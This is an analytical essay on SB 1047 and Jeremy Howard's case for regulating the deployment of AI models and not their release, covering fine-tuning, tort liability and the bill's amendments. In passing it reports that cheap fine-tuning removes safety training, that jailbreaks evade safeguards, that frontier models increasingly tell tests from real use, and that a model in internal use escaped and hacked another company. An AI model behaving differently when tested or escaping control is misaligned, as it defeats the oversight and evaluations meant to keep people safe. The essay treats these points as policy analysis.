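# Releasing AI models and deploying them: the open-source critique of California's SB 1047

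## The bill, the basic terms and the 2023 essay

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a bill in the California Legislature that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and damage on a comparable scale. These requirements would have applied before a developer trained a model, and would have covered developers who published their models for others to download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its opponents included people who publish AI models openly or build on models that others have published. One of them, Jeremy Howard, argued that the law should regulate the use of a model in a working product but not the publication of the model. He had set out the basis for this argument in an essay in July 2023, seven months before Senator Scott Wiener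 introduced the bill.

### A chatbot and the model inside it

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI, and in 2023 its strongest version ran on a model named GPT-4. The model is a mathematical function. A program converts the user's text into numbers, the function computes other numbers from them, and the program converts the result into a reply. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Someone who has the weights and a short program to go with them can run, copy or alter the model.

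Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, which changes its weights.

Fine-tuning a model takes far less data than training it. In its analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's original training, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million of original training. The committee warned that the leaked figure might be unreliable, but even if it were 100 times too high, the ratio would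 still be one to 650,000. Anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove a developer's safety training.

ChatGPT is an AI system made up of the model, the website, the filters on inputs and outputs, the user accounts and the staff who watch for abuse. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights on computers it controls, so users receive only replies to their messages. The company can block a user or withdraw the service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, and build a different chatbot around them, with other filters or none. Howard and most people in the debate call these models "open source", and the bill used that term for a model that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute.

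The bill did not distinguish between a model and a system. It defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024) quotes a nearly identical definition of an AI *system* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body.

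### What SB 1047 required in early June 2024

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy organisations were its sponsors, the term in California for a bill's formal backers: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, it passed on May 21. Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly on June 5, and the terms below are from that version.

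A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The version that the Senate approved had no price test, and it also covered models trained with less computing power if they could be expected to perform as well. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener made the change to answer critics who feared for smaller developers. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day were at about a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill's duties would have applied first to models that nobody had yet built. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, regretted the price test. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations might already cost only $70 million. As computing got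 cheaper, a developer could train ever stronger models without reaching $100 million.

The bill aimed at "critical harms", and the list was short:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it and that injures someone or steals or harms property;
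- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Harms that were about as easy to cause without such a model did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. It also had to write a safety and security protocol and send a copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The protocol had to include the tests that would show whether the model could enable a critical harm, an explanation of how those tests accounted for later fine-tuning by outsiders, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

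A developer could get a "limited duty exemption" from most of these duties by giving reasonable assurance that the model would not come close to a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer had to judge a model before it existed. This was a fair criticism of the exemption but not of the bill as a whole, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model under a protocol. The Assembly committee nonetheless proposed abolishing the exemption.

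After training a model, the developer had to test its capabilities. Before "commercial, public, or widespread use", the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee proposed plainer wording, which required an assessment before a developer used a covered model or made it available to the public. Under either wording, the duty applied both to a company opening a chatbot to customers and to a company posting weights for download. Howard later objected to applying it to companies that post weights.

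The original developer also had to take reasonable precautions against the misuse of versions that other people made, which the bill called derivative models (later drafts say "covered model derivatives"). A version stopped counting as a derivative only if someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the original computing power. Changing a model's behaviour takes little fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every altered copy.

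The shutdown duty was narrower than many opponents believed. It covered copies in the custody or control of the developer or a computing-cluster operator, and it excluded models obtained under a standard open licence. Wiener had said so before the June amendments, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Mowshowitz thought the exclusion was a concession that defeated the rule's purpose, because nobody can stop a model from running once strangers hold its weights.

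The state Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The court could also order the developer to delete the weights, but only after actual harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

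### Howard's 2023 essay

Howard is a data scientist and teacher. He co-founded fast.ai, a research institute that offers free deep learning courses and software, and is the founding chief executive of Answer.AI, a research and development laboratory. He also created ULMFiT, a method that trains a language model on general text and then fine-tunes it for a particular task. Current models are trained in the same order, but much else in them came from other researchers, so fast.ai makes a large claim when its page *About* places ULMFiT at the heart of all today's major language models.

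Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, dated July 10, 2023, began as a review of a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for developing and deploying the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce them and possibly a licence that developers would need before training. Howard received drafts to criticise, and Yo Shavit, one of the paper's authors, helped him sharpen the critique. After the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models to its version of the EU AI Act, Howard widened the critique to cover any regulation of model development.

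Howard compares a model that can attempt nearly any task to a computer or a pen. No manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. He concludes that regulators can ensure models are safe only by keeping people from using them directly, which leaves the public with a narrow service. His example is ChatGPT, whose users could converse with GPT-4 through a controlled interface, while OpenAI's staff could use the model directly.

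He then asks what would happen if AI became extremely powerful. People with the weights can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, which puts them further ahead of people who can only use the service. Anyone else who cares about money or power then has a strong motive to get the weights. Some will train their own model, which Howard estimated would cost around $100 million, an amount hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Others will steal one through bribery, blackmail or hacking, and a stolen model is a file that costs nothing to copy. Large firms, states and criminals end up with the technology, but ordinary people don't. Howard expects such a gap in power to end in subjugation or violence.

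Howard also does not believe that a government could prevent this by controlling computing power. Volunteers can connect their home computers over the internet to train a model together, and the chips they need are also used for computer games. Effective control would require surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit himself had called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". If AI never becomes that powerful, Howard adds, licensing would merely be unnecessary, because ordinary liability for misuse already covers the harms of ordinary technology.

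Howard would instead regulate how models are used and leave their development free. He credits the approach to Alex Engler, a technology policy analyst who proposed to "regulate risky and harmful applications, not open-source AI models". Howard's own argument is that a model only calculates numbers and can do damage only once someone connects it to something that acts, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He distinguished development from usage in 2023 and release from deployment in 2024.

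The essay supports some kinds of regulation. Howard favors the EU's idea of special rules for high-risk applications, such as medicine, with direct liability for the people most responsible for a harm. He would have developers disclose how they built their models and datasets, much as food makers print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would also have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits beforehand. Howard also wants society to harden the infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he admits would be "a big job" but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

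### How far the argument about power reaches

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool is harmless, but this does not prove enough for his argument, because a law can require less than a guarantee. SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from full or practical certainty. The campaign site run by the bill's supporters, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that developers could open-source a covered model after safety tests and a reasonable judgement of the risk. The bill also did not set up a licensing board, the part of the white paper that Howard feared most. His point still has some force, because a developer who publishes weights gives up control over later fine-tuning and can promise less than one who runs a service. A reasonable-assurance rule would therefore be hardest for open developers to meet, especially when the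 models are most capable.

Those are also the most dangerous models to publish. The argument about power depends on an AI being strong enough to decide who rules, and open release would give that same AI to anyone who wanted to build a weapon with it. Howard answers that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that a whole society equipped with the best models will find and fix threats faster than a few companies could. This often works in computer security, because a defender can distribute a repair within days. His answer is much less convincing for biology, where one attacker may be enough and the repair may mean replacing equipment in thousands of laboratories. He also reasons that if AI cannot identify a weak point, it cannot exploit it. Even if that is true, defenders may not be able to fix every weak point before someone exploits it.

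The argument about theft has a similar problem. Publishing the weights would certainly give them to the few capable and unscrupulous groups that might otherwise steal them, and to everyone else as well. A legislator worried about theft could require better security, as SB 1047 did. It is also hard to argue both that the spread of models is impossible to control and that control will leave most people without them. Howard reconciles the two claims by supposing that weights leak mainly to the powerful and the lawless. That could happen, but he offers no evidence that leaked weights would not reach the general public too.

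Publishing weights would not equalise power. Howard notes that Google also has data, chips, data centres and a steady stream of information from its users. A person who downloads a frontier model gains none of these and may not have the hardware to run it. Open release would still let universities, smaller firms and governments examine and adapt a model without its maker's permission, which is a real check on the maker. Howard is therefore right that restricting access does harm, and a safety law ought to count it, but he does not show that this harm outweighs the harm of giving everyone the most dangerous models.

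Howard also urged legislators not to hurry. "We have time," he wrote, relying on a 114-page analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1 percent. By late 2026 other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expected AI of that kind much sooner. Howard's advice to wait depended on the long timeline. A short timeline makes his warning about concentrated power more urgent, but it also leaves less time to harden infrastructure, which his alternative requires.

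## The argument for regulating deployment and not release

Howard first put his case to SB 1047's authors on April 29, 2024, in a personal submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He again compared AI models to other general-purpose tools, and argued that if the law held the makers of such tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could offer them. As in his 2023 essay, he asked for rules on the use of AI rather than its development. He also expected the bill to reduce safety, because open development lets more experts find a model's faults and keeps society from depending on a few suppliers.

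Seven weeks later, on June 17, he set out the argument in full in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). The article rests on two definitions:

- Release is making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for pay.
- Deployment is creating and running a system that uses them, as part of an application or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software can send requests to the model.

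Meta released Llama 3 when it posted the weights. OpenAI deployed GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through an API that other companies used to build products. Howard also counts a developer's use of a model inside its own company as deployment, and he sees no safety reason to treat it differently from other deployment. By this definition, a developer who evaluates a half-trained model by connecting it to outside systems has deployed it, so Howard thinks a law on deployment would need no separate rules for training.

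Counting internal use makes Howard's proposal stricter than a law on commercial products, and a later incident supports him on this point. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes how a model in internal use at one company escaped and hacked into another. Howard's rule would have applied to that model even though nobody outside the company could buy or download it.

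Howard pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy their models without releasing them, so a law regulating release would burden companies like Meta and spare their competitors. He proposed that the bill cover "systems" instead of "models", and that it count the computing power used for all the models in a system. Whoever built and ran the system would have the legal duties, and could test it in its working form and add human oversight, an appeals process and automatic checks on its inputs and outputs.

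### Weights as inert numbers

Howard printed the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, to support his 2023 point that a model only calculates numbers. The program that runs them is under 300 lines long. He granted that people can use weights to do harm, but argued that publishing them does no direct harm, so the law should instead regulate deployment, the step that does.

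Weights cause harm only after someone runs them, but that doesn't settle where a legislator should intervene. A vial of anthrax in a locked freezer harms nobody either, yet the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Ramakrishnan cites the case in discussing developers who store weights carelessly. The comparison is flawed in one respect, because models have many more peaceful uses than anthrax does. But that difference concerns the benefits of models, and it would matter just as much if weights were not inert.

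A developer can no longer prevent misuse of a model once it has published the weights. Howard himself says that there is no technical way to restrict released weights to a chosen group or stop people from fine-tuning them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers generally cannot reverse the release of a model with potential for malicious use, even if they discover the danger later. They can post a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it. A company that keeps the weights can correct the model for every user at once.

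Defenders of open release reply that users can get around the safeguards on closed services too. Users "jailbreak" these services by phrasing requests to evade the safety training, and the UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Ramakrishnan, who cites the institute's result, calls the protections of closed services "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial. The company running a closed service can also fix a vulnerability once it notices one, while the developer of a published model cannot. This is why the decision to publish a model matters much more than the decision to open a chatbot to customers.

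### What fine-tuning does to a promise of safety

Howard's best evidence concerns Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model whose makers had tuned it to follow their government's positions. When the researcher Leonard Lin asked it politically sensitive questions, it answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were a complete lie. Other developers then fine-tuned Qwen 2 into a version called Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Dolphin answered that Taiwan is a sovereign state whose status is in dispute, and that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

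If cost rises in proportion to training time, the same treatment of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $30,000. Howard concluded that developers can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. Requiring them to show that a model is safe before release would then amount to banning the release of the most capable models. *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly describes the bill as requiring developers to guarantee against misuse before training begins.

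The Dolphin example shows that a developer cannot control how a model will behave after strangers have altered it, but not that the bill's actual standard, reasonable assurance, was impossible to meet. The developer can still investigate what an altered version would be *able* to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers simulate malicious tampering before release and judge the model by the worst result. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so it was not written by opponents of openness.

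If even the altered version gives little help towards a weapon or a major cyberattack, the developer has good grounds for assurance, even though it doesn't know what the model will one day say about Taiwan. If the altered version gives a great deal of help, the developer has a reason to hold the weights back, because fine-tuning is cheap. The ban Howard predicts would therefore apply to models that did badly in such a test, not to every model above the bill's threshold.

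The test also has weaknesses. Ramakrishnan notes that outsiders may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, and Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A cautious developer would have to leave a margin for error and would sometimes withhold a harmless model. This is a drawback of regulating release, though a much smaller one than that of a general ban.

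Research since 2024 mostly supports Howard's claim that safeguards are fragile. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning can often undo even methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and that some of the best of these methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. People can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally by adapting the model to an ordinary task. Removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so the problem is worst for the models that SB 1047 was about.

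Removing hazardous material from the training data has worked much better as a safeguard. It makes the dangerous ability much harder to produce through later fine-tuning, and the model performs no worse on unrelated tasks. Howard's statement that nothing can be built into a model is therefore too strong. But filtering is only a partial answer, because a user can give the model the missing information, and researchers have not established which training material leads to which abilities.

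### Electric motors and the law of negligence

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gave the best-known version of the argument about general-purpose tools in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or build motors too small to be useful, which would prevent beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. He proposes that regulators judge each application, not the underlying technology.

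Ng drew on *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model lacks the context to tell a good use from a bad one. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model that writes the text has no information about where the link leads, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners.

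They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This seems right. A model's lack of context is a serious problem when a request is common, but less so when the dangerous knowledge is rare and few people have an innocent need for it, since a developer can leave that knowledge out without making the model much less useful.

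Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, extended the point about tools to blame. Its open letter, which about 140 start-ups signed, put responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor do not go this far. They think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, morally ought to bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but that the law has no way to make them.

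Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, may be such a tool. It supports Ng's position up to a point. Courts have hesitated to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on the maker of a sound component that another company builds into a defective product. Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability for the misuse of AI. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay for the novice's thefts merely because it published the model.

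Negligence works differently because it depends on whether someone took reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable injury. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers, and he says it covers open release. He calls the view that developers should never be held responsible for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", and cites Ng as an example of it. A motor maker has no reason to expect its product to supply the one skill a killer lacks, but a developer can foresee that risk if its own tests show that its model could do so.

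Nobody yet knows how far this liability extends. Courts sometimes limit the duty of care for public policy reasons. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But publishing a model free of charge is unlikely to be a defence in itself. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the idea of an open-source exception to a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, accepts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability always exists unless a law removes it.

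*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who join its scheme from tort suits over misuse by their users. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including internal use. This is close to the line that Howard draws between releasing a model and deploying it. The protection would give developers little incentive to join if makers of general-purpose tools were already immune from such suits.

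In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. This refutes the claim that developer liability would be new, but it does not prove that the bill's particular duties were wise.

Lawsuits are also least effective against developers who release their models openly. Ramakrishnan observes that the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which published model the attacker used, while a company that runs an API can keep records. This gives a developer who fears lawsuits a reason to release its model openly, which is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough and that governments urgently need rules that apply before harm occurs.

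### Howard's concession of June 19

In the June 17 article, Howard argued that the law could ignore release and regulate only deployment without any loss of safety. He qualified this two days later in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), written after a legislative committee told him that the bill's definition of a model came from definitions of systems. He still recommended a law on systems, but wrote that it "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm" and would stop only people who were trying to do the right thing from causing harm by accident.

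Howard's rule, which would regulate deployment and not release, would give up most of what SB 1047 was meant to achieve. People build biological weapons and attack power grids on purpose, and someone prepared to commit mass murder will not submit a system for testing first. The rule would do more about the other harm the bill names, damage by a model acting autonomously, because a careful operator might well prevent it.

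Howard's article gives other examples of harm from deployed systems, such as racially biased policing software and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly cut people off from social services. Many of these systems used small, simple models. These examples are good reasons to regulate applications, but Howard's amended bill would not have covered them either, because he kept the original bill's threshold for computing power.

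A rule on deployment could still hinder some deliberate wrongdoers. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues note, so a criminal without either may depend on a hosting company. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. But this requirement would not cover well-equipped groups that run the model themselves. A skilled team could also strip the safeguards from a large model and post the result for less skilled people to download.

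Howard presented the remaining choice as one of values. A government can in effect ban the release of large models, which gives it more control but leaves direct access to the employees of big companies. Or it can allow wider access, which strengthens both well-meaning and malicious people. He complained that no politician he knew of had faced this choice openly, and for his own answer he referred readers to his 2023 argument about concentrated power.

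Howard was right to state the trade-off plainly, but it depends on facts as well as values. Two legislators who care equally about liberty and security may still disagree about how much a particular model would help an attacker, or about its benefits, and they can use evidence to settle both questions. Howard ended his June 17 article by asking how likely an open-source superintelligence would be to save humanity from extinction. He proposed a "Human Existential Enhancement Factor" to measure such contributions but did not try to estimate it.

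### Judging a release by the risk it adds

A middle option between regulating every release and regulating none is to judge each release by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is the additional risk a release creates compared with the models and other technologies that people can already use, given existing defences. SB 1047 contained a version of this idea, excluding harms that were about as easy to cause without a covered model. Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers used this approach and found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in the production of sexual images of people without their consent.

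The cybersecurity finding dates from before models became very good at finding vulnerabilities. Ramakrishnan recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also said that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at this work. Such a model is much more useful to attackers than the models of early 2024 were. It is also more useful to defenders, who can repair their software if they get the model first.

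Tse and colleagues describe open-weight models as increasingly reaching the frontier, and would base the scrutiny of each release on how its capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. A more capable release would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, an equally capable one would get standard tests, and one well below them would get only a light check. They also argue that an ability tolerable in a closed service may be too dangerous in an open release, because anyone can remove the safeguards. How much risk a society can tolerate depends on its defences, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make a previously unacceptable model acceptable.

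Z.AI followed this approach when it released GLM-5.3. Because the model could be misused, vetted security partners first evaluated it under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is strong evidence against Howard's prediction that checks before release would make release impossible, although one company's voluntary checks are easier to meet than a legal duty with penalties.

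The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on what the release is compared with. An open release may seem to add no risk if a closed model has the same ability, but the closed model has monitoring and safeguards that its developer can repair. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can already get without those protections. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

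Howard's position is most convincing when an equally capable model is already available for download. He pointed out in 2024 that Chinese companies made most of the strongest open models. Forbidding Meta to publish a similar one would have hurt American researchers considerably while barely hindering an attacker. His position is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because no earlier release has made that ability available and nobody can recall the model once it is out.

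## What changed in SB 1047, and the veto

Between June and August 2024, Senator Wiener accepted amendments that relieved developers of several duties over copies of models they no longer controlled. He did not accept Howard's main request, and the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor, still prohibited a developer from publishing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

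The changes came in four rounds. Wiener amended the bill on June 5, and the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of it at a hearing on June 18. Smaller amendments followed on July 3, and Wiener's last major set is dated August 15. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day.

### "Model" or "system"

Howard had noticed in June that the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" described a system. On June 19 the privacy committee told him that the wording came from AB 2885, another California bill, which was meant to give "artificial intelligence" one meaning across several state laws. The committee also sent him the older definitions that the drafters had combined, and he found that all of them described systems. He concluded that SB 1047 covered none of the largest models, because a base model is not yet a system.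 He again proposed changing "model" to "system" throughout the bill.

Howard was right about where the wording came from, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Courts read a definition together with the rest of a statute. The California Legislature's text of June 5 identified a covered model by the computing power used to train it, defined a weight as a numerical parameter in a model, and required developers to guard the weights against theft. It also classed a model combined with other software as a derivative, which would have made little sense if a model were already a complete system. Even the disputed definition fits a base model fairly well, since a base model run by a short program takes in text and computes what text to produce. A judge would probably have held that the bill covered base models, but a company facing a large penalty could have argued otherwise, so the drafters had good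 reason to fix the wording.

Legislators changed the definition in the opposite way from what Howard wanted. By July 3 they had attached the AB 2885 wording to "artificial intelligence" alone, and the enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the term "covered model". "Artificial intelligence model" no longer had its own definition, so a court would have given the phrase its ordinary meaning, which includes base models. The amendment removed Howard's textual argument but did not address his objection.

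Howard's change would have taken release out of the bill altogether, which he thought would serve Wiener's stated aim of letting open-source developers comply. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had already argued against that approach at a town hall before the June amendments. Transformer reported Kagan as saying that the harms in question were already illegal, and that making them illegal would not stop a terrorist organisation with a powerful model.

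### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Under the bill as it stood before June 5, a developer was responsible for every later version of its model unless someone had trained the new one entirely independently. A company that published weights could have been responsible for a much larger model that strangers later built from them. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw. Later versions set a limit on fine-tuning, above which responsibility passed to whoever did it.

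| Version | Fine-tuning needed to pass on responsibility | Share of the training of a 10^26-operation model | Share of the training of a 10^27-operation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | More than 25 percent of the original computing power | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| June committee amendments | 3 × 10^25 operations | 30 percent | 3 percent |
| August 15 | 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | At least 30 percent | At least 3 percent |

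The committee's fixed number made it easier to pass on responsibility for the very largest models and slightly harder for those just over the bill's threshold. The $10 million condition would have made no difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, the rough estimate that Mowshowitz cited, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, already more than the condition required. As computing became cheaper, the $10 million condition would eventually have become the stricter of the two.

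All of these limits were far above the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behaviour. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, fine-tuning at Dolphin's 0.03 percent would take 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the committee's limit. The original developer would have remained responsible for a copy modified this way.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its analysis that the original developer had to answer for a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, since a tiny amount of fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behaviour. This was close to Howard's objection, although the committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". Its solution was to let the new Frontier Model Division revise the fine-tuning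 limit from 2027.

No single limit could have satisfied everyone who works with open models. A limit of 3 × 10^22 operations would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for a copy like Dolphin, but it would have made a hobbyist who spent $30,000 responsible for testing for mass-casualty risks. A high limit protects the hobbyist but leaves the original developer responsible for more copies.

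The August amendments favoured people who modify models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer, and no agency could have lowered that figure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this condition in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for the open-source ecosystem. The amendments also counted only a person's own fine-tuning, because an open model may already have had an unknown amount before its release. These changes helped small firms and researchers, but not a company like Meta that was deciding whether to publish a covered model.

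The drafters may also have created a gap by accident. In the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a covered model derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this covers only expensive fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned for $30,000 would not have been a covered model, and the fine-tuning would not have made it a derivative, so the original developer would not have been responsible for the kind of copy that worried the committee.

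Hardly anyone read the clause that way. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the August text, concluded that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning below $10 million. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog concluded the same. The bill was vetoed before any court had to decide, but a court could have supported this reading either by treating the $10 million as part of the limit that the fine-tuning had to stay below, or by relying on the separate duty to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

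### Copies the developer no longer controls

Open-source critics succeeded most clearly in changing the shutdown duty. Many developers feared that they would have to build a remote off switch into any model they published. The June 5 text exempted openly licensed copies, and the committee then simplified the wording so that a developer could build the switch into its hardware instead of the model. In its analysis, the committee promised that people who download models would not find "an immutable kill switch" inside them. The July text still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, but the enrolled text narrowed this to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

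A downloaded model could still have been shut down on rented computers. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster, not the model's developer, would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer was training or running models. This would have affected only very large users.

The bill's incident reporting rules also became narrower. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had complained on April 3 that the rules were vague and would deter open-source development. From June 5, the bill required developers to report incidents affecting derivatives only for derivatives they controlled. The enrolled text still gave developers 72 hours to report theft of the weights or a serious failure of safeguards, but it did not require them to track what other people did with published copies.

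Mowshowitz's objection to the shutdown exemption is right about its effect and applies to both changes, which spared the models that nobody can recall. But developers could not have fulfilled a duty to shut down copies on other people's computers, so the duty would have amounted to a ban on releasing any covered model, however safe. It makes more sense to decide whether a model is safe to release beforehand, while the developer can still withhold it.

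### The decision to release

The June 5 text required a developer to "refrain from initiating" public use of a covered model while an unreasonable risk remained. The committee thought that "refrain" might only require a developer to try not to do so. Its analysis treated Howard's two terms as synonyms, describing the clause in the same passage as a ban on the "deployment" of dangerous models and as a duty to try not to "release" them. The committee then explicitly prohibited developers from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The hearing took place on June 18, the day after Howard published his article.

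The August amendments both narrowed and widened this ban. The July text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the enrolled text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The full copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the ban also came to cover any use of a model beyond training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so a company could no longer avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal work. Howard also considered internal use to be deployment, though he would have included some evaluation as well.

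The Legislature rejected his view on publication. The enrolled bill excluded harms that did not result from the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. This protected developers from blame for unrelated events, but it also implied that publishing a model can be enough to make a developer responsible for a later harm.

The August amendments gave developers an easier general standard by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Developers would not have had to vouch for the outcome, which partly answered Howard's complaint that nobody can guarantee the safety of a model on its own. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The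 Attorney General could have sought penalties based on training costs only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

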